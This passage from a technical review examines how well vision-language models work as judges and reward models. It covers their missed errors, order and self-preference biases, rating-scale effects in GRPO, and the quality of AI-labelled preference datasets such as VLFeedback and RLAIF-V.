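In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four much newer judges. They generated images for 750 prompts, had a model edit an error into each, and had people check the results. Some edits turned out to be harmless, and a good judge should leave its score unchanged for those. The first two columns give the percentage of images whose score didn't change when the judge saw each version separately. The last column gives the percentage of direct comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the original over the version with the error.

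| Judge | Unchanged after an error | Unchanged after a harmless edit | Error missed in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2 | 54.7 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6 | 62.7 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | 64.0 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8 | 68.3 | 32.8 |

The first column probably understates how often the judges miss errors, because it counts any change in score as a detection and scores often changed after harmless edits too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changed for 54% of the images with errors and 45% of those with harmless edits.

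Physically implausible details, such as shadows that point toward the light, were the hardest errors for judges to detect, while clashes of style, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon, were the easiest.

Model judges also have trouble with unusual objects. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) compares a model judge with people on 300 images of six objects, including the mridangam, a South Indian drum. Agreement ranged from 78% to 88%, and the judge approved too many images for five of the six objects. People accepted only about 10% of the mridangam images, so a judge that rejected all of them would have agreed with people about 90% of the time.

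Model judges may be somewhat better at spotting flawed lettering than other flaws. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), general-purpose models, including the older GPT-4o, mostly did no better than chance at telling whether an image contained each of seven types of artifact. They did better on symbols, perhaps because VLMs are trained so heavily to read text.

### Resolution, zooming and reasoning

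Higher resolution helps a judge only if the detail was too small to see. Vo and colleagues rescaled their images to 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels on the longer side and found little difference. But a detail like a dog's fifth leg is large enough to see at all three sizes, so higher resolution could still help with small hands and distant signs.

The closest evidence on zooming comes from tests that hid the surroundings. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy by 21 points by masking the background, while Alzahrani and colleagues raised it by only 4.3 points by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. People had already marked the relevant parts for the blurring test, whereas a judge would have to find the suspicious area itself before zooming in. Vo and colleagues also report that models underused the tools available to them.

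Reasoning has helped a little with counting. It raised accuracy on altered objects by 3.8 points for the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with it. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. The fall may partly be because models reason longer on questions that are harder for them.

More reasoning can make judges worse at evaluating images. Khan and colleagues found that a medium reasoning budget worked best for scoring single images and that larger budgets generally made comparisons worse. Judges also sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score. In Hwang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1 mini, black borders raised scores by 10.4% without step-by-step reasoning and by 7.4% with it. Boxes lowered scores by 1.0% without step-by-step reasoning but raised them by 4.1% with it.

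Having the judge compare images on separate criteria helped more, cutting the share of errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed from 31.5% to 17.7%. However, Khan and colleagues counted only the criteria relevant to the error they had introduced, and a developer training a generator wouldn't know in advance which criteria were relevant.

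## Order, self-preference and score-scale biases

A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the outputs, the model that produced them, and the rating scale the developer chose. Order bias mostly adds noise to training, because the policy can't control where its outputs appear. Self-preference can reward the policy for errors it shares with the judge. A poorly chosen scale can leave a group of outputs with no training signal or a mostly noisy one.

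### Order

To measure order bias, researchers show a judge the same two outputs twice, swapping their positions the second time. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers a different output after the swap. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, instead use the difference in accuracy between the two orders. Others report how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%.

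These last two measures can hide a lot of inconsistency. Suppose a judge picks whichever output comes first on a share $a$ of pairs, picks whichever comes second on a share $b$, and is consistent on the rest. Without ties, the first position wins

$$\frac{1-a-b}{2} + a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

of the time. If $a$ and $b$ are both 20%, the judge appears unbiased even though order decides 40% of its verdicts.

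In *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA and CogVLM consistently favored one position. When the prompt for ranking several answers included the sample sequence "ABCD", LLaVA returned that exact order in 88.2% of responses. Including more examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The researchers also tested for length bias by having GPT-4 expand answers without changing their meaning, which raised GPT-4V's scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 5 and Gemini's by 0.75. This preference for longer answers overlaps with the informativeness bias that Zou and colleagues later measured.

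Order mattered at least as much for generated images. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen et al., 2024) tested how well judges picked the image that matched the prompt. InternVL-Chat was right 75.8% of the time when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat had the opposite bias, scoring 31.1% and 73.0% respectively. Averaging over both orders gives accuracies of 55.3% and 52.1%, but hides how unreliable each verdict was. A stricter measure, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls consistent accuracy, counts a judge as right only if it is right in both orders. InternVL-Chat can't have scored above 34.8% on that measure.

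*MEDit-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash tended to favor whichever video came first when comparing human and AI video edits. Repeated runs in the same order gave very similar results, so a majority vote over such runs would make the verdicts look reliable without removing the bias.

The more detailed recent figures come from text and audio. For text judges, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. By the formula above, order decided at least 38% of Qwen's verdicts and at least 8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, ignoring ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small text judges on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3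 8B. Among audio judges in *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), SpeechJudge favored the second position, with an accuracy gap of 29.4 points, while Qwen2.5-Omni favored the first. Because the direction of the bias varies, a developer has to test the particular judge.

Judging each pair in both orders, as *Multimodal RewardBench 2* does, removes the false preference. If the judge picks the first output both times, each output gets one win and the pair becomes a tie. But this doesn't show which output is better, and it doubles the number of calls. A developer who labels preference pairs for DPO and drops the inconsistent ones would need about 2.7 calls per usable pair at Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's inconsistency rate and 8.4 at Llama 3 8B's. The dropped pairs are also likely to be the ones closest in quality, which are common when both outputs come from the same policy.

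Randomizing the order of the outputs takes no extra compute, but it only turns position bias into noise. It matters most when position would otherwise correlate with the source of an output. If a developer always puts a larger model's captions first and the judge favors the first position, the labels will favor the larger model, and DPO will train the policy toward that model's style whether or not its captions are better.

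### Self-preference

A judge that scores its own captions highly may be biased, or its captions may be better. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, try to separate these explanations with a method called Philautia-Eval. They had 12 VLMs write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, which gave 54,000 captions. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with human reference captions and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores.

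Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to captions from model $i$. The method standardizes these averages in two steps:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\text{std}_i(\Phi_{ij})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\text{std}_j(z_{ij})}$$

The first step compares each judge's scores with that judge's own average to remove differences in leniency, which were large. With references, DeepSeek-VL2's scores averaged 0.819 out of 1 and Molmo's averaged 0.490. The second step compares the 12 judges' scores for the same model's captions to remove the quality that the judges agree on. If every judge rates Gemini's captions highly, that counts as quality, and only the amount by which Gemini rates them higher than the other judges do counts as self-preference, $s_{ii}$.

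All 12 models had positive self-preference scores, both with and without references. If there were no bias and the signs were independent coin flips, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. The table shows eight of the models, and its last column gives the scores that Pomms, the ensemble Koyama and colleagues propose, assigned to each model's captions.

| Model | Its own captions, with references | Its own captions, without references | Pomms, without references |
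|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0.67 |

These scores measure how much a judge's rating of its own captions stands out from the other judges' ratings, not how many points it adds. With 12 judges, the maximum is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.32, which a judge reaches if the other 11 give identical ratings and its own is higher by any amount. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.03 therefore means that it was nearly alone in rating its captions so highly, but the inflation may be small. The scores also depend on which judges are included. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that leaving LLaVA-1.5 out raised Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference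 score from 0.49 to 0.93.

Some models also favored related models. Four of the 12 models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use a Qwen language model. Nine of the 12 scores they gave each other were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four. LLaVA-1.5 favored its successors, scoring LLaVA-NeXT's captions at 1.40 and LLaVA-OneVision's at 1.30. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image encoder to its language model. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favored each other, and Koyama and colleagues couldn't determine why, because developers of proprietary models don't disclose their training data.

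Some of this may not be favoritism. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a photo of wood as beehives, mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there, and then gave the caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their own averages. Gemini may prefer text it would be likely to write, as the researchers propose, or it may have misread the photo the same way twice. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, and it has no human ratings to show when a judge that disagrees with the rest is right.

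Pomms combines the scores of several judges, with weights fitted to human ratings of captions. The version in the table uses GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. Its scores for the 12 models' captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, while the models scored their own captions between 0.86 and 3.03. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a weighted average of five judges is usually close to the average of all 12, which the method treats as unbiased.

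Agreement with people is a better test of the ensemble. On the caption benchmark Nebula, Pomms had a rank correlation of 56.4 with human ratings (where 100 is perfect), compared with 56.1 for GPT-4o alone. On Flickr8k-Expert, Pomms scored 59.0, below GPT-4o's 61.5. A smaller ensemble of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2-9B beat GPT-4o on both, with 56.6 and 62.7. The smaller ensemble looks like the better choice for training, since it also needs three judge calls per caption rather than five.

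When the judge and the policy come from the same model family or, in the extreme case, are the same model, the effect depends on which outputs the judge compares. In GRPO, every caption in a group comes from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the family's captions cancels out. But if the judge and the policy both mistake wood for beehives, a caption that mentions beehives can outscore a correct one, and training will reinforce the error. If the judge favors text to which it assigns high probability, GRPO will also push the policy toward the family's usual phrasing.

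The self-preference bonus doesn't cancel out when the judge compares captions from different models, such as when it filters a mixed dataset or labels preference pairs. It can also inflate a trained policy's evaluation scores if the developer uses a judge from the policy's own model family. Koyama and colleagues tested only captioning and didn't train a policy on the scores, so the size of these effects is unknown.

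### Rating scales

Many judges use only part of their scale. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, LLaVA, CogVLM and Gemini gave most answers about 4 out of 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too few negative judgments.

Scores can also vary between prompts. A judge might average 8 out of 10 for captions of a single dog and 5 for captions of a crowded street, simply because it finds more to criticize in the street captions. As with CLIPScore, this distorts filtering with a single threshold but not GRPO's comparisons within a group.

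Changing the scale can help, but the evidence on which scale works best is mixed. In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen and colleagues had 15 VLMs judge image pairs using several numerical ranges and verbal scales, including a five-level one from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". The 11 open models averaged 28.2% accuracy with the five verbal levels, compared with 22.7% on a scale from 0 to 5 and 28.4% on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper's conclusion that open models judge more accurately in words than in numbers therefore depends on the numerical range. The four proprietary models did worse with the five verbal levels (56.0%) than on the 0 to 10 scale (63.0%).

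At least some of the apparent differences between score scales could come from the order of the images. InternVL-Chat's accuracy ranged from 18.9% with ten verbal levels to 75.8% on the 0 to 10 scale, but the 75.8% is identical to its result in the order test when the better image came first. Qwen-VL-Chat's 31.1% also matches its result with the better image first.

### Ties and near-ties in GRPO

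A coarse scale often produces groups of identical scores, such as four images that all get 4 out of 5. All four advantages are then zero, so the scores provide no training signal.

A finer scale can cause the opposite problem. Suppose four images get scores of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804. The mean is 0.8025 and the standard deviation is about 0.00112, so the advantages are

$$-1.34,\quad -0.45,\quad +0.45,\quad +1.34$$

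When rewards are normalized by their group's standard deviation, four images scored 0.001 apart get exactly the same advantages as four scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the judge's scores vary by a standard deviation of 0.01 from run to run, and the true gap between the best and worst images is 0.003, a new run will rank those two correctly only about 58% of the time.

Real judges are often noisier than this. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee and colleagues measured how much judges' scores on a 1-to-10 scale varied between repeated runs. The variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Random errors waste computation but partly cancel out over many groups, whereas a small, consistent bias does not. If a judge scores darker images 0.001 higher, GRPO can turn that into a strong push toward dark images when the other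 score differences in a group are just as small.

### Win rates in place of scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call these inflated differences an "illusory advantage". Their solution is to have a judge compare every pair of images in a group of $G$ and use each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The indicator is 1 if the judge prefers image $x_i$ to image $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO then normalizes the win rates as usual. The researchers trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with several rewards and tested it on GenEval and on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which Gemini 2.5 Pro grades:

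| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge, with 10% of verdicts flipped | 67.92 | 70.12 |

Training on win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that compares pairs of images directly, gave the best results, and random errors in its verdicts did little harm. It scored 5.84 points higher than training directly on UnifiedReward's scores. Most of that gain seems to come from the change of judge, since converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates accounts for only 0.7 points. The images themselves are stronger evidence for using win rates. They became unnaturally dark when the generator was trained on UnifiedReward's scores,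 and converting those scores to win rates substantially reduced the problem.

Win rates also don't solve the near-tie problem by themselves. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and GRPO turns these into the same advantages as before, ±1.34 and ±0.45, however similar the images are. Converting scores to win rates can also widen the difference in advantage between nearly tied images. With scores of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.900, ordinary GRPO gives the first three images almost equal advantages, between −0.60 and −0.55. With win rates, their advantages range from −1.34 to +0.45.

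A more direct solution is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as *FLORA* does. Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking advantages would only weaken the updates, and training would still push the generator toward unreliable scores. This objection is fair when the judge has a consistent bias, but a pairwise judge can have consistent biases too.

With eight images per group, the comparisons raised the number of judge requests per training step from 32 to 112 and scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds. With 16 images, requests rose from 64 to 480 and time from 5 to 22 seconds. The 112 requests cover four groups with 28 pairs each, so the judge apparently compared each pair in only one order.

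Judging each pair of images in only one order makes the method vulnerable to order bias. If eight images were equally good and the judge always chose the first image in each pair, an image that came first in all its comparisons would get an advantage of +1.53, and one that always came second could get −1.53. Judging each pair in both orders would remove this false signal by making all eight win rates equal, but it would raise the number of requests per step to 224.

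## Preference datasets labelled by proprietary judges

Calling a proprietary judge at every training step is slow and expensive, so many developers have the judge label a large set of answers once, then train on the stored labels. This is called preference distillation because it passes a strong model's preferences on to a weaker one. It also passes on the judge's mistakes, and nothing in the finished dataset shows which labels are wrong.

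### From instructions to preference pairs

The first large dataset of this kind for VLMs was VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labeled. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, built it from 80,258 instructions, and Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, expanded it to 82,385. The process has five steps:

1. The researchers collected instructions about 67,000 images from existing datasets. About half are general questions and requests for descriptions. The rest cover areas such as documents, medical images and attempts to elicit harmful answers.
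2. For each instruction, they sampled answers from at least four models in a pool of 12, which included GPT-4V itself.
3. They gave GPT-4V the image, the instruction and the answers. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, with a reason for each rating.
4. They averaged the three ratings and paired up the answers to each instruction. The answer with the higher average became the winner, and they discarded ties. Four answers form up to six pairs, and the dataset has about 399,400 in total.
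5. They trained a policy on the pairs with DPO. Other developers have used the same pairs to train reward models.

Because the fourth step averages the ratings, helpfulness can outweigh faithfulness. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it ranks above a more faithful answer rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine the ratings.

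Proprietary judges are attractive because they are cheaper than human labelers. At the reported $0.004 per instruction, labeling the whole dataset cost about $330. Human labels for the 10,000 samples in LLaVA-RLHF cost $0.50 each, or about $5,000 in total.

### The quality of GPT-4V's labels

In the 2023 paper, GPT-4V agreed with each of three human annotators on an average of 83.1% of 100 random comparisons. In the 2024 paper, it agreed with people on 76% of 200 comparisons, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. On the instructions meant to elicit harmful answers, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. The samples are small enough that the drop from 83.1% to 76% could be due to chance.

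Many of the random comparisons were easy because the 12 models differed so much in quality. GPT-4V rated its own answers 4.70 on average and those of the weakest model, MMICL, 2.35. Agreement was probably lower on closely matched answers, as Zheng and colleagues found for text.

Li and colleagues describe two pairs on which every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. One question was whether a white-framed clock hung on the wall. It did, but GPT-4V failed to detect it and chose the answer that denied it was there. The other question asked for the main objects in a photo. One model answered in a single sentence that they were a cow and a calf in a barn. Another wrote a long, rambling paragraph that mentioned nonexistent ear tags and broke off mid-sentence. GPT-4V chose the paragraph. It wrote that no calf was visible and gave the short answer a 1 for both faithfulness and helpfulness, so one misreading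 of the image lowered both scores.

The second case fits a warning in the 2024 paper that relying on GPT-4V may favor verbose but inaccurate answers. The researchers also note that GPT-4V's high ratings for its own answers may partly reflect self-preference.

### What Silkie gained from the ratings

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on VLFeedback to produce Silkie, which scored higher than the original model on all six general benchmarks they used. On MME, where the questions have fixed answers, its score rose by 6.9% for perception and 9.5% for cognition. On MMHal-Bench, which tests for invented details, its score rose from 2.89 to 3.02.

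The researchers also trained the same model in simpler ways, which helps show how much the ratings contributed. MM-Vet, in the last column, tests combinations of skills.

| Training | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen-VL-Chat) | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| Imitating GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO, longest answer always wins | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer always wins | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
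| DPO, GPT-4V's ratings decide (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |

The ratings clearly reflect more than a preference for long answers or for GPT-4V's own answers. But simply imitating GPT-4V's answers worked slightly better than DPO on both of these benchmarks. The case for using the ratings depends on the reasoning results, because DPO raised scores on the MathVista and MMMU tests while imitation lowered them.

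Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4V's labels with human ones. They trained one model on RLHF-V, a set of 1,400 human-labeled examples aimed at reducing invented details, and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback. The VLFeedback pairs improved results on MME perception and MM-Vet but left those on MME cognition and MMHal-Bench roughly unchanged. RLHF-V improved results on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MM-Vet and MME cognition.

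This experiment can't establish the 2024 paper's conclusion that AI labels drive broader improvement than human labels. VLFeedback covers many problems while RLHF-V covers only one, so the range of instructions could explain the result regardless of who labelled them. The samples were also tiny. 1,400 instructions is under 2% of VLFeedback, and in a separate test, training on less than a fifth of that dataset had almost no effect.

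The effect of training on safety depended on the mix of instructions. Training on all of VLFeedback made no significant difference, because only 2,127 of its instructions concerned safety. Training on only those instructions raised the average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19.

### Checking one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the proprietary judge with an open one by making its task easier. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20." It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, and an open VLM answers it from the image. If the VLM gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as an error. The answer's score is minus the number of errors:

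$$S = -n_{\text{rej}}$$

An answer with one rejected claim beats an answer with three. The same model generates all the answers to an instruction, using different random seeds, so the winner and loser have a similar style and differ mainly in content.

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on equal amounts of data from several sources. The last column gives the percentage of image descriptions that mentioned objects not in the image. Before training, this was 54.5%.

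| Source of labels | Pairs on which people agreed | Descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answer at once | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |

The comparison between the two LLaVA-NeXT rows is the most convincing. The same judge produced nearly useless labels when it rated whole answers and very good ones when it checked single claims. The 92.3% for VLFeedback doesn't contradict the 76% that Li and colleagues measured, because Yu and colleagues also counted a pair as correct when people thought the two answers were equally good.

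Label accuracy explains only some of the results in the table. OmniLMM's labels were slightly less accurate than GPT-4V's, but training on them reduced invented objects more. This is probably because the answers GPT-4V labelled for VLFeedback came from a dozen other models. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the winning answers with ones that people had written or corrected. The share of descriptions with invented objects rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, although the change should have improved the data. They suggest that the model learned superficial differences in style instead of accuracy.

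Counting errors can favour answers that say very little. The researchers partly control for this by dropping pairs with very short winners until winners and losers have nearly the same average length, but a vague answer of normal length can still win. The method also takes a lot of computation. Collecting the data took 48 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 6 hours for training.

### Human comparisons

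In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can't yet make the fine distinctions that good preference data requires. They had more than 50 annotators spend two months ranking answers to about 30,000 questions about images, video and safety, producing over 120,000 preference pairs. The answers came from strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When all the answers to a question were equally bad, annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they added errors to one.

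The work took more than eight minutes for each question that called for a long answer about an image, so the 9,575 in the dataset would have taken over 1,200 hours.

To support using human labellers, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched the human choice on only 58% of 170 test pairs. That argument is weaker now, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 82% in a later comparison on the same benchmark, although GPT-5.2 reached only 68%.

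Even this dataset relies partly on a proprietary model. The annotators' explanations were too brief to train a critic well, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them, with instructions to add no new claims. They also used GPT-4o to grade the trained models on every benchmark that needed a judge.

### Repairing older datasets

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label a dataset published in April 2026. They object that GPT-4V, which rated the answers in VLFeedback, had no reference answer to check against, so its ratings were unreliable whenever it couldn't answer the question itself. They also object that the better answers in MM-RLHF often came from the same few strong models, so a reward model could learn to recognize those models' style.

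Their process addresses both problems. A single model writes all the initial answers to a question, and GPT-5.2 receives a reference answer before it scores them on six criteria. If all the answers are bad, a proprietary model uses the reference to write a better one. If all are good, the original model answers again from an image with added noise, which produces a worse answer in the same style. GPT-5.2 also scores each answer separately, since its scores for a whole list may depend on the order. The researchers keep a pair only if the same answer wins under both sets of scores.

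This last filter reduced the data from 405,000 pairs to 337,000. A reward model trained on the smaller set was still more accurate, at 78.7% over three benchmarks compared with 76.9% for the larger set.

They then added 133,000 pairs based on human choices between generated images, which made 470,000, and turned to five older datasets, including VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and MM-RLHF. The repair works in rounds:

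1. Several reward models vote on each older pair. Among the pairs where they favor the labeled loser, the researchers reverse the half with the strongest disagreement.
2. The newest version of their own reward model checks every label and accepts those it agrees with.
3. A group of VLMs judges the remaining pairs in both orders, and the majority decides. The researchers discard ties.
4. They retrain the reward model on the combined data, use it to check all the labels again, and then train once more.

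The first round covered three of the older datasets and the second covered the other two. The table gives the reward model's accuracy at each stage. The overall figure also includes the 170 pairs from MM-RLHF's benchmark.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| New data plus unrepaired older data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
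| After round 1 | 869,000 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| After round 2 | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

Adding the older data without repairs doubled the size of the training set and lowered the score by almost four points. Repairing the older data recovered the loss, but the final score was only 1.1 points higher than without it, and there was no gain on Multimodal RewardBench. A developer with a good new dataset may reasonably decide that the older ones aren't worth the trouble.

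The repair can also preserve errors. If the reward model shares a bias with the original labeler, it accepts the biased labels in the second step, and no other model checks them. MM-RLHF's human labels go through the same vote, so the models can overrule annotators who noticed something the models missed.

### Inherited errors

Random labeling errors do limited damage. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and the judge flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. The student then learns

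$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, $p'$ is 0.68. The student is less confident but still ranks A higher, and it will do so as long as the judge flips fewer than half the labels. A student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher. The reward model trained only on GPT-5.2's labels scored 78.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 74.1% as a judge on the same benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had access to reference answers during labeling, which probably explains part of the gap.

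Consistent errors do more harm than random errors, as they do in GRPO. If the judge always prefers a rambling answer to a short correct one, more data only strengthens that preference in the student model.

These errors can also spread to later datasets. *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) reuses 20,000 VLFeedback pairs in which the two answers' average ratings differ by more than 0.6, and has GPT-4o write a reason for each preference. This filter should make the labels more reliable, but the mislabeled clock and cow pairs would both pass it, with gaps of 1.33 and 1.67. For pairs like these, GPT-4o has to justify the wrong choice, and the critic learns the justification along with the label.

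Checking old labels becomes harder once the provider withdraws the model that produced them. VLFeedback's labels came from a preview version of GPT-4V. Without access to that version, nobody can test how stable its ratings were or have it rate new answers by the same standard. This matters because one model's ratings changed oddly between the 2023 and 2024 papers. The average rating of LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers fell from 3.98 to 3.06, while most other models' averages barely changed. The added safety instructions are too few to explain a drop that large.

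A proprietary judge's terms of use can also restrict how its labels are used. OpenAI's terms in 2023 and 2024, for example, barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. It isn't clear how such a rule applies to an academic dataset that a company later trains on, so a developer should check the terms that applied to the judge model as well as the dataset's license.

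### Testing a student with its teacher

A student model can also look better than it is if the model that labeled its training data, or a closely related one, grades the results. The student learns to produce outputs that the labeling model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, and the grader then gives the same kinds of outputs high scores in the test.

The evidence on the size of this effect for Silkie is limited but reassuring. Yu and colleagues ran their own tests of Silkie and Qwen-VL-Chat. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 found invented details in 38.5% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers and 32.3% of Silkie's. When people checked 146 answers from each model, they found invented details in 61.0% of Qwen-VL-Chat's and 54.1% of Silkie's. The human figures are higher partly because that sample included long descriptions, but the improvement was about the same size. Silkie's gains on MME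 can't come from a grader that favours it either, because the answers there are fixed.

The MM-RLHF results are harder to interpret because GPT-4o wrote some of the answers in the training data and also graded the trained models. After training, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average score on MMHal-Bench rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of its answers with invented details stayed at 38.54%. The answers may have become more helpful in other ways, or closer to GPT-4o's preferences, and the scores alone don't show which.

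*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses one fixed version of its judge, a GPT-4.1 snapshot from April 2025, which makes results within the study comparable. Fixing the version doesn't remove a bias that the judge shares with the labeller. To remove that bias, a developer needs human ratings, questions with fixed answers, or at least a judge from a different model family.

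## Training open critics and reward models

Developers who don't want to depend on a proprietary judge can train an open VLM instead. They mostly choose among three designs: a scalar reward model that outputs only a number, a critic trained on examples to explain its verdicts, and a critic trained by reinforcement learning to reach the right preference. The design determines how much compute each verdict takes, but the training pairs seem to have more influence on what the judge rewards.

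### Three designs

A scalar reward model, like HPSv3, is a VLM with a small scoring head that outputs one number. IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL-Reward, both 7-billion-parameter models from 2025, work this way. *You Only Judge Once* gives the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 as the preferred answer's score lead grows from 0 to 2. Training the reward model requires only preference pairs, but the pairs don't record why one answer was better, so the model can learn shortcuts such as judging answers by length.

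*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives an early account of how a large developer trained a vision reward model. Meta combined the image-processing layers of Llama 3's vision model with the language layers of a reward model already trained on text. It froze the language layers, which generally improved accuracy, especially when a verdict depended on knowledge or writing quality. It also penalized large scores to stop them from drifting, since Bradley-Terry constrains only the differences between scores. Most of the preference pairs came from human annotators, but Meta made extra rejected answers by changing words that depended on the image, such as numbers or visible text. Perception-Judge later used the same idea to make a judge check the image.

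To build a written critic, the developer collects example assessments, usually from a proprietary model, and trains the VLM to make each token of them more likely. Prometheus-Vision, from January 2024, is a LLaVA model trained on 150,000 pieces of GPT-4V feedback and 15,000 GPT-written scoring rubrics. The developer can read such a critic's reasons, but the loss weights every token equally. If an assessment is 100 tokens long and only one token identifies the winner, 99% of the terms in the loss concern the rest of the text.

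Reinforcement learning shifts the emphasis back to the verdict. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward as 1 point for following the required format and 1 point for choosing the answer that people preferred. If a critic writes eight correctly formatted assessments of a pair and six reach the right choice, GRPO gives those six an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73. R1-Reward (2025) was also trained this way. The weakness is that, format aside, the reward depends only on the final choice. With only two answers to choose from, a critic will often pick the right one by luck despite faulty reasoning, and training then reinforces that reasoning.

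| Design | Loss or reward | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | Bradley-Terry | Preference pairs | One pass per answer |
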